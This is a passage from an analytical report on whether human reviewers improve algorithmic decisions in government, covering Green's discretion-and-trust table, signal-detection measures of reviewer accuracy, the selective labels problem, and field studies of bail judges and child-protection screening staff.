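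Loomis made a similar complaint about group data, and his expert witness compared COMPAS to the way insurers sort drivers into risk groups. Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that judges' growing use of predictive algorithms is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that arguments based on the flaws of human decision-makers tend to leave out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

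Officials generalise too. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of thieves will probably assess the next one partly by the others. But, unlike an algorithm, she can notice a difference that nobody foresaw and set the pattern aside. This is an argument for human judgement only where the reviewer has the time and information to notice such differences.

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. He considers four grounds for one: accuracy across the population, the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual decisions, and wider harm to society. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. Human decisions can also be costly. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, but under community pressure the city went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower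 rate. (Flint's tool judged pipes and not people, so the example bears on accuracy more than on dignity.)

Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, broadens this to a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the European right has failed on every ground offered for it, including accuracy and dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency.

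Huq and Binns are closer than they appear, because Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgements. They could therefore agree that a machine may calculate a pension and that a person should decide whether a parent is fit to keep a child. It is harder to say how much of government falls between these cases. Refusing someone an advance on her benefit involves both a prediction about fraud and a judgement about how much hardship to risk to prevent it.

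Binns gives an agency a good reason to keep reviewers who don't improve accuracy, but only if they consider what people tell them. An official who signs without reading the file does nothing for individual justice, and she may make matters worse by letting the person affected believe that someone listened.

### Green's table and two decisions

Green proposes that agencies decide whether an algorithm belongs in a decision before they decide how people should review it. They should first reject uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. Many critics put police facial recognition in this group. For other uses, he compares how much discretion the decision needs with how trustworthy the algorithm is.

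| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

The need for discretion is high when officials must apply vague or conflicting goals to cases that are hard to classify in advance. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous tests show it is accurate and fair at the task, if it predicts something the agency can measure properly, and if its code, training data and development are open to scrutiny. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence. COMPAS would fall in the top right cell for sentencing, since its formula was secret and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin.

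Officials need almost no discretion to calculate, for example, a child allowance that depends only on household income and the number of children. If tests show that the software applies the rule correctly, the decision belongs in the bottom left cell, where Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. A reviewer who added a little for families she found deserving would give different amounts to families with the same income and number of children. She is useful for correcting wrong data, such as an old income figure, and for answering for the result.

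A child-protection referral is very different. In Allegheny County, staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate with the help of a score that predicts whether the child will be removed from home. They need a lot of discretion because they have to weigh the danger to the child against the harm an investigation can do to a family. Whether the score is trustworthy is debatable, partly because removal from home is an official decision and only an indirect sign of abuse. If the score isn't trustworthy enough, people should decide without it; if it is, they may use it if research shows that it helps them. The county stresses that supervisors have full discretion, but under Green's approach that is not enough without evidence that they use the score well.

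The two cells of the table that depend on research have no answer until someone does that research, although Green's default there is to leave the decision to people. Even with the research, the agency has to decide what counts as a benefit. Green mentions accuracy and fairness as common standards, but the table has no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. It also has no cutoff between "low" and "high", and Green accepts that many decisions will fall in between.

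Whether a decision needs discretion is itself a political question. One legislature may want a strict formula for hardship payments, and another may want officials to judge each family's needs. The table also accounts for the quality of the algorithm but not of the officials, so a decision goes back to people when the algorithm is mediocre, even where the people are worse. Green's demand for research partly addresses this, but the top right cell has no exception for cases where officials do worse than the algorithm.

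The table also does not address whether someone refused by a trustworthy algorithm under a clear rule should still be able to put her case to a person. The agency has to decide that separately, because Green's two dimensions do not cover it.

Many schemes also contain more than one kind of decision. The child allowance is harder to decide if the agency must first determine whether a new partner counts as part of the household. The agency can then leave the arithmetic to the software and ask an official to decide about the partner, using a written standard.

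## Measuring whether human review improves decisions

Once an agency knows what its reviewers are supposed to achieve, it can check whether they achieve it. Green notes that policies requiring human oversight rarely cite evidence that it works. He finds this striking because governments often defend the algorithms themselves as "evidence-based".

The measures below fit reviewers whose job is to correct errors. They also work for reviewers who weigh facts the algorithm leaves out, if the agency counts an output as wrong whenever it does not fit the full facts of the case. They do not measure whether anyone listened to the claimant or whether a named official can answer for the decision.

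### Two offices compared

Suppose every output is a yes or a no, so overriding a wrong output always gives the right decision. A reviewed case can then end in four ways.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Output is right** | Correct decision | Added error |
| **Output is wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |

The next table shows the standard measures for two invented offices. Each office reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. Staff in Office A override 100 outputs, 80 of them wrong. Staff in Office B override 1,000, 150 of them wrong.

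| Measure | Formula | Office A | Office B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | Overrides ÷ reviewed cases | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% | 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10% |
| Catch rate | Caught errors ÷ wrong outputs | 80 ÷ 500 = 16% | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% |
| Override accuracy | Caught errors ÷ overrides | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15% |
| Net effect of review | Caught errors − added errors | 80 − 20 = +60 | 150 − 850 = −700 |
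| Errors left after review | Wrong outputs − net effect | 440 | 1,200 |

If staff overrode nothing, 500 decisions would be wrong. Office A's staff reduce that number slightly, while Office B's staff more than double it. But Office B has the higher override rate and the higher catch rate, so an auditor who looked only at those two figures would wrongly conclude that Office B's staff were doing better.

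Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. But some errors matter more than others. In a fraud check like DWP's, where staff review only flagged requests, a missed error means refusing an honest claimant, and an added error means paying a dishonest one. If an agency thought the refusal was six times as bad as the payment, Office B's review would be barely worth having, because 150 × 6 is slightly more than 850. Office A's would still be much better. Office B's review is better than Office A's only if the refusal is about twelve times as bad. An agency should choose this ratio before it sees the results, because otherwise it can pick one that makes its reviewers look good.

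When a decision has more than two possible answers, such as how much to pay, a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another, so the agency has to count the wrong decisions before and after review.

### Better than the algorithm or better than people alone

The net effect compares the reviewed decisions with what the algorithm would have done alone. An agency might also want to know whether its staff would do better without the algorithm. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, made both comparisons with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students.

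Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests. They then lowered its accuracy to 90 per cent for the first ten recordings, 60 per cent for the next ten, 50 per cent for the ten after that and zero for the last ten. Half the participants classified each sound before they saw the advice, which let the researchers measure unassisted performance.

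On the first ten recordings, participants got about 81 per cent right, less than they would have by following the system every time. On the last ten, when the system was always wrong, they got about 58 per cent right. The net effect of their review was therefore negative while the system was good and strongly positive once it was useless. But by then participants did worse with its advice than without it, and only six of the 48 reported noticing the decline before the researchers asked about it directly.

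This was a laboratory task with a very abrupt decline, but it shows that a large positive net effect may only mean that the agency bought a bad algorithm. The agency should also report how many errors remain and, if it can, how many its staff make when they work alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use the word "synergy" for oversight in which people and AI together do better than either would alone. They consider this more demanding than catching errors or taking over when a system fails.

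### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

Office B's staff might be poor at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or they might be too quick to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates the two.

When applied to review, signal detection theory assumes that each file leaves the reviewer with some degree of doubt about the output. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some right outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer overrides the output when her doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average doubt caused by wrong outputs and by right ones, measured in standard deviations. The threshold's distance from the midpoint between those two averages is written c. A high positive c means that she needs strong doubts before she overrides.

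Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the catch rate and F is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, and any spreadsheet can calculate it.

| | H | F | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
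| Office A | 80 ÷ 500 = 16% | 20 ÷ 9,500 = 0.2% | 1.87 | 1.93 |
| Office B | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 850 ÷ 9,500 = 8.9% | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Office A's staff are much better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, and they are also less inclined to object. Office B's staff still do better than chance, since 15 per cent of their overrides were correct, compared with about 5 per cent if they had picked cases at random.

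Suppose Office A's staff kept their sensitivity but objected as readily as Office B's. By the same formulas, they would catch about 250 errors and add about 290, leaving about 540, which is slightly worse than having no reviewers. When 95 per cent of outputs are right, even capable reviewers add more errors than they remove if they object on moderate doubts.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies signal detection theory to people who work with automated systems. In the theory, the best threshold depends on the person's sensitivity, how common the errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. For a reviewer, it is:

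best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[k × (1 − p) ÷ p]

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is the harm from an added error divided by the harm from a missed one. If the two are equally harmful, Office A's best threshold is about 1.58. Its staff would then override about 190 cases, or just under 2 per cent, and leave about 427 errors. If a missed error is five times as harmful as an added one, their best override rate rises to nearly 8 per cent. With equal harms, Office B's best threshold is about 3.6, so its staff should override almost no cases until they get better at spotting errors.

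These figures help an agency decide what to fix. Low sensitivity suggests that reviewers need better information, more time or more training. A badly placed threshold suggests that they have misjudged how often the algorithm is wrong, or that their incentives make them too reluctant or too willing to object. But errors affect claimants whatever the cause, so the agency should judge the review itself by its net effect.

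The formulas assume that reviewers' doubts about right outputs and about wrong outputs follow two normal curves with the same spread. Wixted warns that real data often violate this assumption. He considers the area under the ROC curve a more robust measure, but to calculate it for individual reviewers, an agency would normally have to ask them how confident they are in each decision. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly zero, for example when a reviewer has never overridden a right output. The usual fix is to replace the zero count with half a case, although collecting more cases is better.

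### What experiments with the theory have found

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using signal detection theory to study how well people catch inaccurate and unfair outputs. Later experiments suggest that two common shortcuts, measuring accuracy and counting overrides, can mislead.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in Britain whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked without AI. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, with or without extra explanations or tools. Others got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

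Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present, with thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people without AI. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation.

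In a fraud office, a lower threshold for seeing a problem would mean more accusations against honest people, and an agency that measured only accuracy could miss this. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their thresholds. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles.

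A high override rate can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether reviewers reject the right recommendations. At the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals rejected the advice in 45 per cent of cases, so they were not rubber-stamping it, but they were no more likely to reject it when the AI was biased. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

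### When nobody sees the outcome

All of these measures except the override rate require knowing which outputs were wrong, and the decision itself often makes this impossible. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of a judge who refuses bail. A detained defendant cannot miss his court date or commit a crime outside jail, so nobody learns what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects child-protection hotlines, where the outcome is visible only for the reports that staff investigate.

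The agency wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of a bad outcome for people with characteristics X. Its records show only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability for those of them whom an official decided to release. The two differ if the official noticed something that isn't in the records. For example, if judges release the young men who turn up with a supportive parent, the records will make young men in general look safer than they are.

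How badly this affects a review depends on the direction of its overrides. If staff review only cases flagged as fraud, every override is a payment. The agency can follow up those payments and learn, at least roughly, how many were fraudulent, which is enough to calculate override accuracy and the net effect. But it never learns how many of the people it refused were honest, so it cannot calculate the catch rate. For bail, the agency can check a judge's decision to release someone against the algorithm's advice, but not a decision to detain someone against it.

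When mistakes do little harm, the simplest remedy is to ignore the algorithm for a small random sample of cases. A benefits agency could pay some flagged advances without review and track the outcomes. Each advance is about £570, so the agency could afford to do this for a few hundred. The same test would be unacceptable for reports of child abuse.

Another remedy uses differences in how strict officials are. If an agency assigns cases more or less at random, lenient and strict officials see similar people. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method called "contraction" that relies on this similarity. Researchers start with the people whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. They use an algorithm to choose which of these people to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compare the outcomes of those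 still released with the outcomes of the people the stricter judge released. An agency could compare its reviewers with its algorithm in the same way, but the method provides little information about people whom even the lenient officials would have detained.

Researchers can also fill in missing outcomes by assuming that a case was a bad risk if several officials consistently rejected similar ones. This takes little effort, but it is unreliable if the officials share a prejudice, because their decisions are then judged against that same prejudice.

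When officials can see information that is missing from the records, the data may support only a range of answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses such ranges to examine whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions. If an agency can say only that the net effect of review lies between +20 and +90, it still knows that its reviewers help.

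### When people disagree about the right answer

Some outputs are hard to call right or wrong even with complete information. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that no system can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once. They also warn that without a concrete standard, an agency can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

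A good remedy is to have a panel of experienced officials use the original files to decide a sample of cases again. The panel should not see the algorithm's output or the reviewer's decision, because its members are as prone to automation bias as anyone else. The sample should mix accepted and overridden cases so that the panel cannot guess which cases were overridden.

At least two panel members should decide each case separately before they discuss it. If they disagree on one case in five, many of the reviewer's apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion, and the agency should report the cases they disagree on as contested. Panel members may also share the habits of the office they come from. And because they work from a file, they cannot ask the claimant questions, even where an answer changed the reviewer's mind.

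### Rare errors and small groups

Office A's staff accept 9,900 outputs, of which 420 are wrong. A panel that checked a random 100 of the 9,900 would find about four errors, too few to estimate the catch rate precisely.

The net effect depends only on the overrides, since both caught and added errors come from them. Office A's panel could calculate it exactly by re-deciding all 100 overrides, as far as the panel's own judgement is reliable. To estimate the catch rate as well, the panel would have to check a large sample of accepted cases and scale up the result. If it checked 1,000 and found 42 errors, it would estimate about 416 missed errors in all, which gives a catch rate of 80 ÷ 496, or 16 per cent. Seeded test cases can reduce this work.

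When errors are rare, the panel's own mistakes also matter more. If it wrongly marked 2 per cent of the correct outputs in that sample as errors, it would report 19 false errors alongside the 42 real ones. Someone should therefore recheck every output the panel marks as wrong.

An overall figure can also hide harm to a particular group. Suppose that 2,000 of Office A's cases involve people who need an interpreter, and that these cases include 200 of the 500 wrong outputs. Staff override 20 outputs in this group, but only five of the 20 were wrong. The net effect for this group is −10, and the catch rate is 2.5 per cent. For everyone else, the net effect is +70 and the catch rate is 25 per cent, which leaves the office's overall net effect at +60.

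A reviewer who sees one file at a time will probably not notice this pattern. Gaube and colleagues give monitoring fairness between groups as an example of oversight that uses combined data from days or weeks of decisions. The agency therefore has to calculate its measures separately for each group, over a longer period if the group is small, and decide which differences count as unfair. For example, even if the catch rate is the same for two groups, the agency may wrongly refuse a larger share of honest people in one of them because the algorithm makes more errors about that group.

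### Constant agreement and override targets

The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should treat such a system as if it made the decisions by itself and add effective oversight. This is a sensible precaution. But the EDPS also says that police in Durham, England, showed a classic case of automation bias because they frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending. We can't tell whether they did without knowing how often they followed the tool when it was wrong.

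A low override rate can be correct, as Office A's best rate of just under 2 per cent shows. If its algorithm made only 50 errors in 10,000 cases and costs were equal, the best number of overrides under the same formulas would be only two or three. The agency might then reasonably ask whether it needs people to check every case for errors. When reviewers constantly agree with the algorithm, the agency should therefore have a panel re-decide some of the accepted cases. If the panel finds hardly any errors, the reviewers were right to agree.

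Office A's figures also show how much harm an override target could do. Suppose a manager told the office to override 5 per cent of outputs. If the staff acted in good faith and added the most doubtful of the remaining cases, they would catch about 240 errors and add about 260, leaving 520, which is more than with no review. If they picked the extra 400 cases at random to save time, they would leave about 800 errors. They could also meet the target by overriding cases in which nobody was likely to complain.

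Staff could game other targets too. A reviewer who overrides everything has a catch rate of 100 per cent, and one who overrides a single obvious mistake all year has perfect override accuracy. The net effect is harder to game because every careless override lowers it, provided someone other than the reviewers' managers decides which outputs were wrong.

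## What field studies of overrides have found

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, notes that several field studies found judges often overriding algorithms rather than rubber-stamping them. Whether judges override the algorithm in the right cases is a more useful question than how often they do so. Studies of staff at child-protection agencies have had more encouraging results.

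### Judges who went back to their old habits

Many American courts adopted risk scores in the hope of jailing fewer people. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that models trained on bail data could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. But a court gets these gains only if judges act on the predictions. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, stress that a risk tool's effects depend on how judges use it.

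Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, wrote that there was "virtually no evidence" on how risk assessment tools affect jailing, crime or racial disparities once judges have them. Her own results for Kentucky, which made risk assessment mandatory for bail decisions, were disappointing. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that gain was gone by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the magazine that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

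Alex Albright's 2019 study of the same state, as summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), found that the gap in jailing between Black and white defendants grew after the reform, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, so more white defendants benefited from its lenient recommendations. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) adds that the reform did not increase the total number of releases. This fits with Stevenson's result if some of the people released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

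Albright's comparison is good evidence that the overrides were inconsistent, but weaker evidence that any particular override was wrong, because two people with the same score can differ in ways a judge may properly consider. Still, Kentucky wanted the tool to make decisions more lenient and more uniform, and overrides like these worked against both aims.

Virginia gives judges a risk score at sentencing. According to *Ghosting the Machine*, judges there gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same score, and they varied widely in whether and how they followed the score's advice. *Judging Risk* also reports that judges varied widely in their use of risk assessment and were divided in their attitudes to it. Sentencing has several lawful aims, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, so it is hard to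 say how good these overrides were.

### Whether judges beat the algorithm

Bail is easier to study because the legal aim is narrower. Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before the case ends. The researchers call either event "misconduct". They analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, the judge received a report with two risk scores from one to six, the facts behind them and a recommendation to release or detain.

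Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because comparing misconduct rates alone would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, they asked how many would have committed misconduct if the algorithm had picked the 80 with the lowest risk scores. In signal detection terms, matching the release rates removes differences in threshold, so the comparison measures differences in sensitivity.

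To deal with the selective labels problem, the researchers relied on the court's more or less random assignment of judges within each shift. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody. That gave them an estimate of the misconduct rate for all defendants below the score, including those who stayed in jail. They repeated this for a range of scores.

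On average, the defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's choices would have had, an increase of about 15 per cent. The researchers estimate that following the algorithm would have prevented about 300 incidents a year without jailing anyone extra. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than they would have done by choosing at random. The misconduct rate among people the judges released was 15.9 per cent, while the estimate for releasing everyone was only 14.7 per cent. (Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.)

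The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, so their success did not come from deferring to it more often. Experience, party, race, gender and having a law degree did not predict which judges beat the algorithm, although former police officers were less likely to do so. The better judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in their decisions, so the others were probably not giving up accuracy for fairness.

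The finding that most judges did worse than chance is much less certain than the finding that most did worse than the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, compared with six for the 90 per cent figure. Both findings depend on extending the line correctly. When the researchers relied less on this step, they still found that at least 87 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. They got similar results when they counted only violent offences or weighted incidents by their cost to society. Angelova and colleagues have since published the paper in the Review of Economic Studies.

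The setting may matter more than the statistics. These judges usually decided before the hearing, based on the written report. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant questions. Judges who hear from the defendant and both lawyers might do better.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how risk scores affect judges' decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as, to its authors' knowledge, the first such trial in a real-world setting. A judge decided whether to ask an arrested person for cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random half of cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores with a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891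 cases, about 40 per cent of those enrolled in the trial.

The recommendation had little effect. The judge agreed with it in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and about 75 per cent after seeing it. Access to the scores did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. But the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, which looks like the opposite of the mid-Atlantic result.

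| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, when the judge saw the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides of lenient advice | 12% | 11% |
| Overrides of harsh advice | 54% | 48% |
| How researchers set the algorithm's leniency | To match each judge | As the court had configured it |
| Who did better | The algorithm, against about 90% of judges | The judge, unless unnecessary cash bail matters little |

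The judges overrode at very similar rates, so the disagreement probably has more to do with what they were compared with. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's harsh recommendations as they stood. In the cases where the judge did not see them, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of people and the judge imposed it on 25 per cent. A judge who was no better than the algorithm at telling risky people from safe ones could still have scored better by imposing cash bail on fewer people. Only about 5 per cent of cases led to a new violent crime, so on that measure almost every extra demand for cash bail counts as a mistake.

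The result therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive.

Another limit, which Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, is that the published analysis of the trial evaluates only one judge. The mid-Atlantic judges differed so much that we can infer little about other judges from this one, who might have been in the top 10 per cent.

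### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Since August 2016, software has given hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, risk scores from 1 to 20 for calls. It labels some of the highest-scoring calls "mandatory", but staff can still close these calls if a supervisor agrees.

For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The database returned zeros for some facts about a family's past, and the model used those zeros to calculate its score. Researchers could later work out what the score should have been, so the accidental errors worked much like seeded test cases for the county's staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would have been unethical to introduce such errors on purpose.

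Their data cover 11,802 calls, excluding those that staff were legally required to investigate. Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after its introduction, but the rate for calls that deserved a "mandatory" label rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

They also noticed when a score was too low. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. The investigators' findings supported these choices. Of the families they visited in that range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15 per cent of the rest.

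Staff were much worse at noticing scores that were too high. They corrected for these only in the top range, and only partly. They investigated 57 per cent of the calls that the screen wrongly labelled "mandatory", compared with 66 per cent of all calls with that label. Some of those families may have needed a visit because of what the caller said, but others were probably investigated because of a software fault.

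This study is the best-known evidence in favour of human review, but it counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have calculated from the correct records. Staff could open those records themselves and see history that the model had missed. The study does not show whether they would notice when the model worked as designed but was mistaken about a child. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones.

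De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of the selective overrides that Albright saw in Kentucky. After staff began using the tool, they investigated slightly fewer calls about Black children and slightly more about white children. Neighbourhood poverty made no clear difference to how often they investigated the highest-risk calls.

### A trial with hospital records

The Allegheny study compares good scores with bad ones, so it does not show whether children are better off when staff have a score at all. Grimon and Mills tested this in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports and send an investigator to about 30 per cent of the families. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly chose the households for which teams could look up a score. The trial included 4,681 children.

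The score, again from 1 to 20, predicts whether a child will go into foster care within two years. It is based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and does not include the new allegation. It came with no recommendation, so strictly speaking the teams had nothing to override, and they could use it as they liked. Their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was available.

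Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's decisions. They built one index from six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with abuse or neglect, such as injuries and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose team had access to the score (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the difference in the index between children who later went into foster care and those who did not. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower, but a difference at least that large would appear about 7 per cent of the time if the score had no effect.

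These results are promising but not very strong. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no significant change in how many children were reported again or went into foster care, although the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in foster care. Reassuringly, when a team tried to look up a score and the system failed, the children did no better than the control group.

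The teams got these results by moving visits towards children who were in more danger, as hospital records later showed, rather than by following the score. They carried out about the same number of investigations as before and did not visit high-scoring families more often, so an auditor who measured only how often they agreed with the score would have concluded that it was useless. Their notes suggest that the score summed up the family's history, which left more of the discussion for the new allegation and for what had changed at home. A high score was also a poor reason for a visit if an investigator had been there recently, and 30 per cent of the children with the top score had had such a visit within the past year.

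The evidence on race is weaker. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. The gap nearly disappeared when teams had the score, but the trial included only about 170 Black children. Gaps in harm by race, sex, ethnicity and income also narrowed, though not by a statistically significant amount. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for these gaps, but it came from a problem with a software command, and the authors corrected it.

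The county could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have done. They conclude that staff who had the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and that forcing staff to investigate every family above some cutoff would not have helped. These estimates are less certain than the trial's results. The closest thing to a replication is Fitzpatrick and colleagues' trial of a similar tool in another agency. Grimon and Mills report that the pandemic and a different way of assigning families left that trial too small to show whether children were better off.

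### Why overrides help in some places and harm in others

The child-protection staff had important information that their algorithms lacked. In Colorado, the score did not account for the allegation that the team had met to discuss. In Allegheny, staff had heard the call and could open the correct records. The mid-Atlantic judges had less to add because they worked mainly from a report that already listed every fact the algorithm used.

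That report contained some additional information, such as signs of mental illness or a threat to a witness. Every judge received it, but they used it differently. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The others were also too ready to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will come to court. More information therefore helps only officials who know which parts of it matter.

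The kind of task matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where a person could find out the truth, from prediction, where some uncertainty always remains. An official who sees that the computer has missed three earlier reports about a family is doing something like diagnosis. A judge who jails a man with a low score because the man seems unreliable is trying to out-predict a statistical model, which people are usually bad at. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* gives two practical reasons to allow overrides, errors in the data and unusual facts about the case, both of which an official can often check.

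Fear probably explains some of the bad overrides. Angelova and colleagues studied judges after they had heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The worse judges then jailed more low-risk defendants, although the earlier case was almost no guide to the risk those defendants posed, and misconduct did not measurably fall. We can't tell whether these judges feared being blamed for another such crime or simply had the earlier case fresh in their minds.

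The Allegheny results also fit this explanation. Staff corrected scores that were too low much more than scores that were too high, and leaving a child in danger is surely the mistake they fear most. But staff may also have found it easier to spot an earlier report that the model had missed than to work out why a score was too high.

Officials do not always err on the harsh side. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes another pressure on judges. Relying on a score that misrepresents someone's risk can damage a judge's reputation, which gives judges a reason to be wary of even a tool that is accurate on average.

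Poor feedback may explain the rest, since the selective labels problem hides outcomes from officials as well as from researchers, but the field studies offer only indirect evidence on this. Experienced mid-Atlantic judges did no better than newer ones, and judges who did badly in the first half of their cases mostly did badly in the second half too. So judges do not seem to learn this skill from experience. None of these studies gave officials regular reports on how their own overrides had turned out, so we do not know how much such reports would help.

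Prior experience may also matter. The Allegheny staff had learned to make these decisions before the algorithm was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would be as good at spotting its mistakes.

### How Green's claim holds up

The mid-Atlantic study came out the year after Green's survey and is probably the strongest field evidence for his view that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require of them. Angelova and colleagues also cite evidence from outside government, where Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode a job test's recommendations hired worse employees.

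The child-protection studies are evidence against the broader claim that people mostly override badly. Staff in two agencies often departed from the scores and, as far as anyone can tell, had good reason on the whole. But both agencies used tools from the same family, which Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues helped develop, and the Colorado trial is part of a research programme she co-leads. Both agencies also let outsiders examine their decisions, and De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that organisations are rarely so open about a technical fault. Agencies that welcome researchers may well have better staff and procedures than those that don't, so the results could overstate how well staff override scores in child protection generally.

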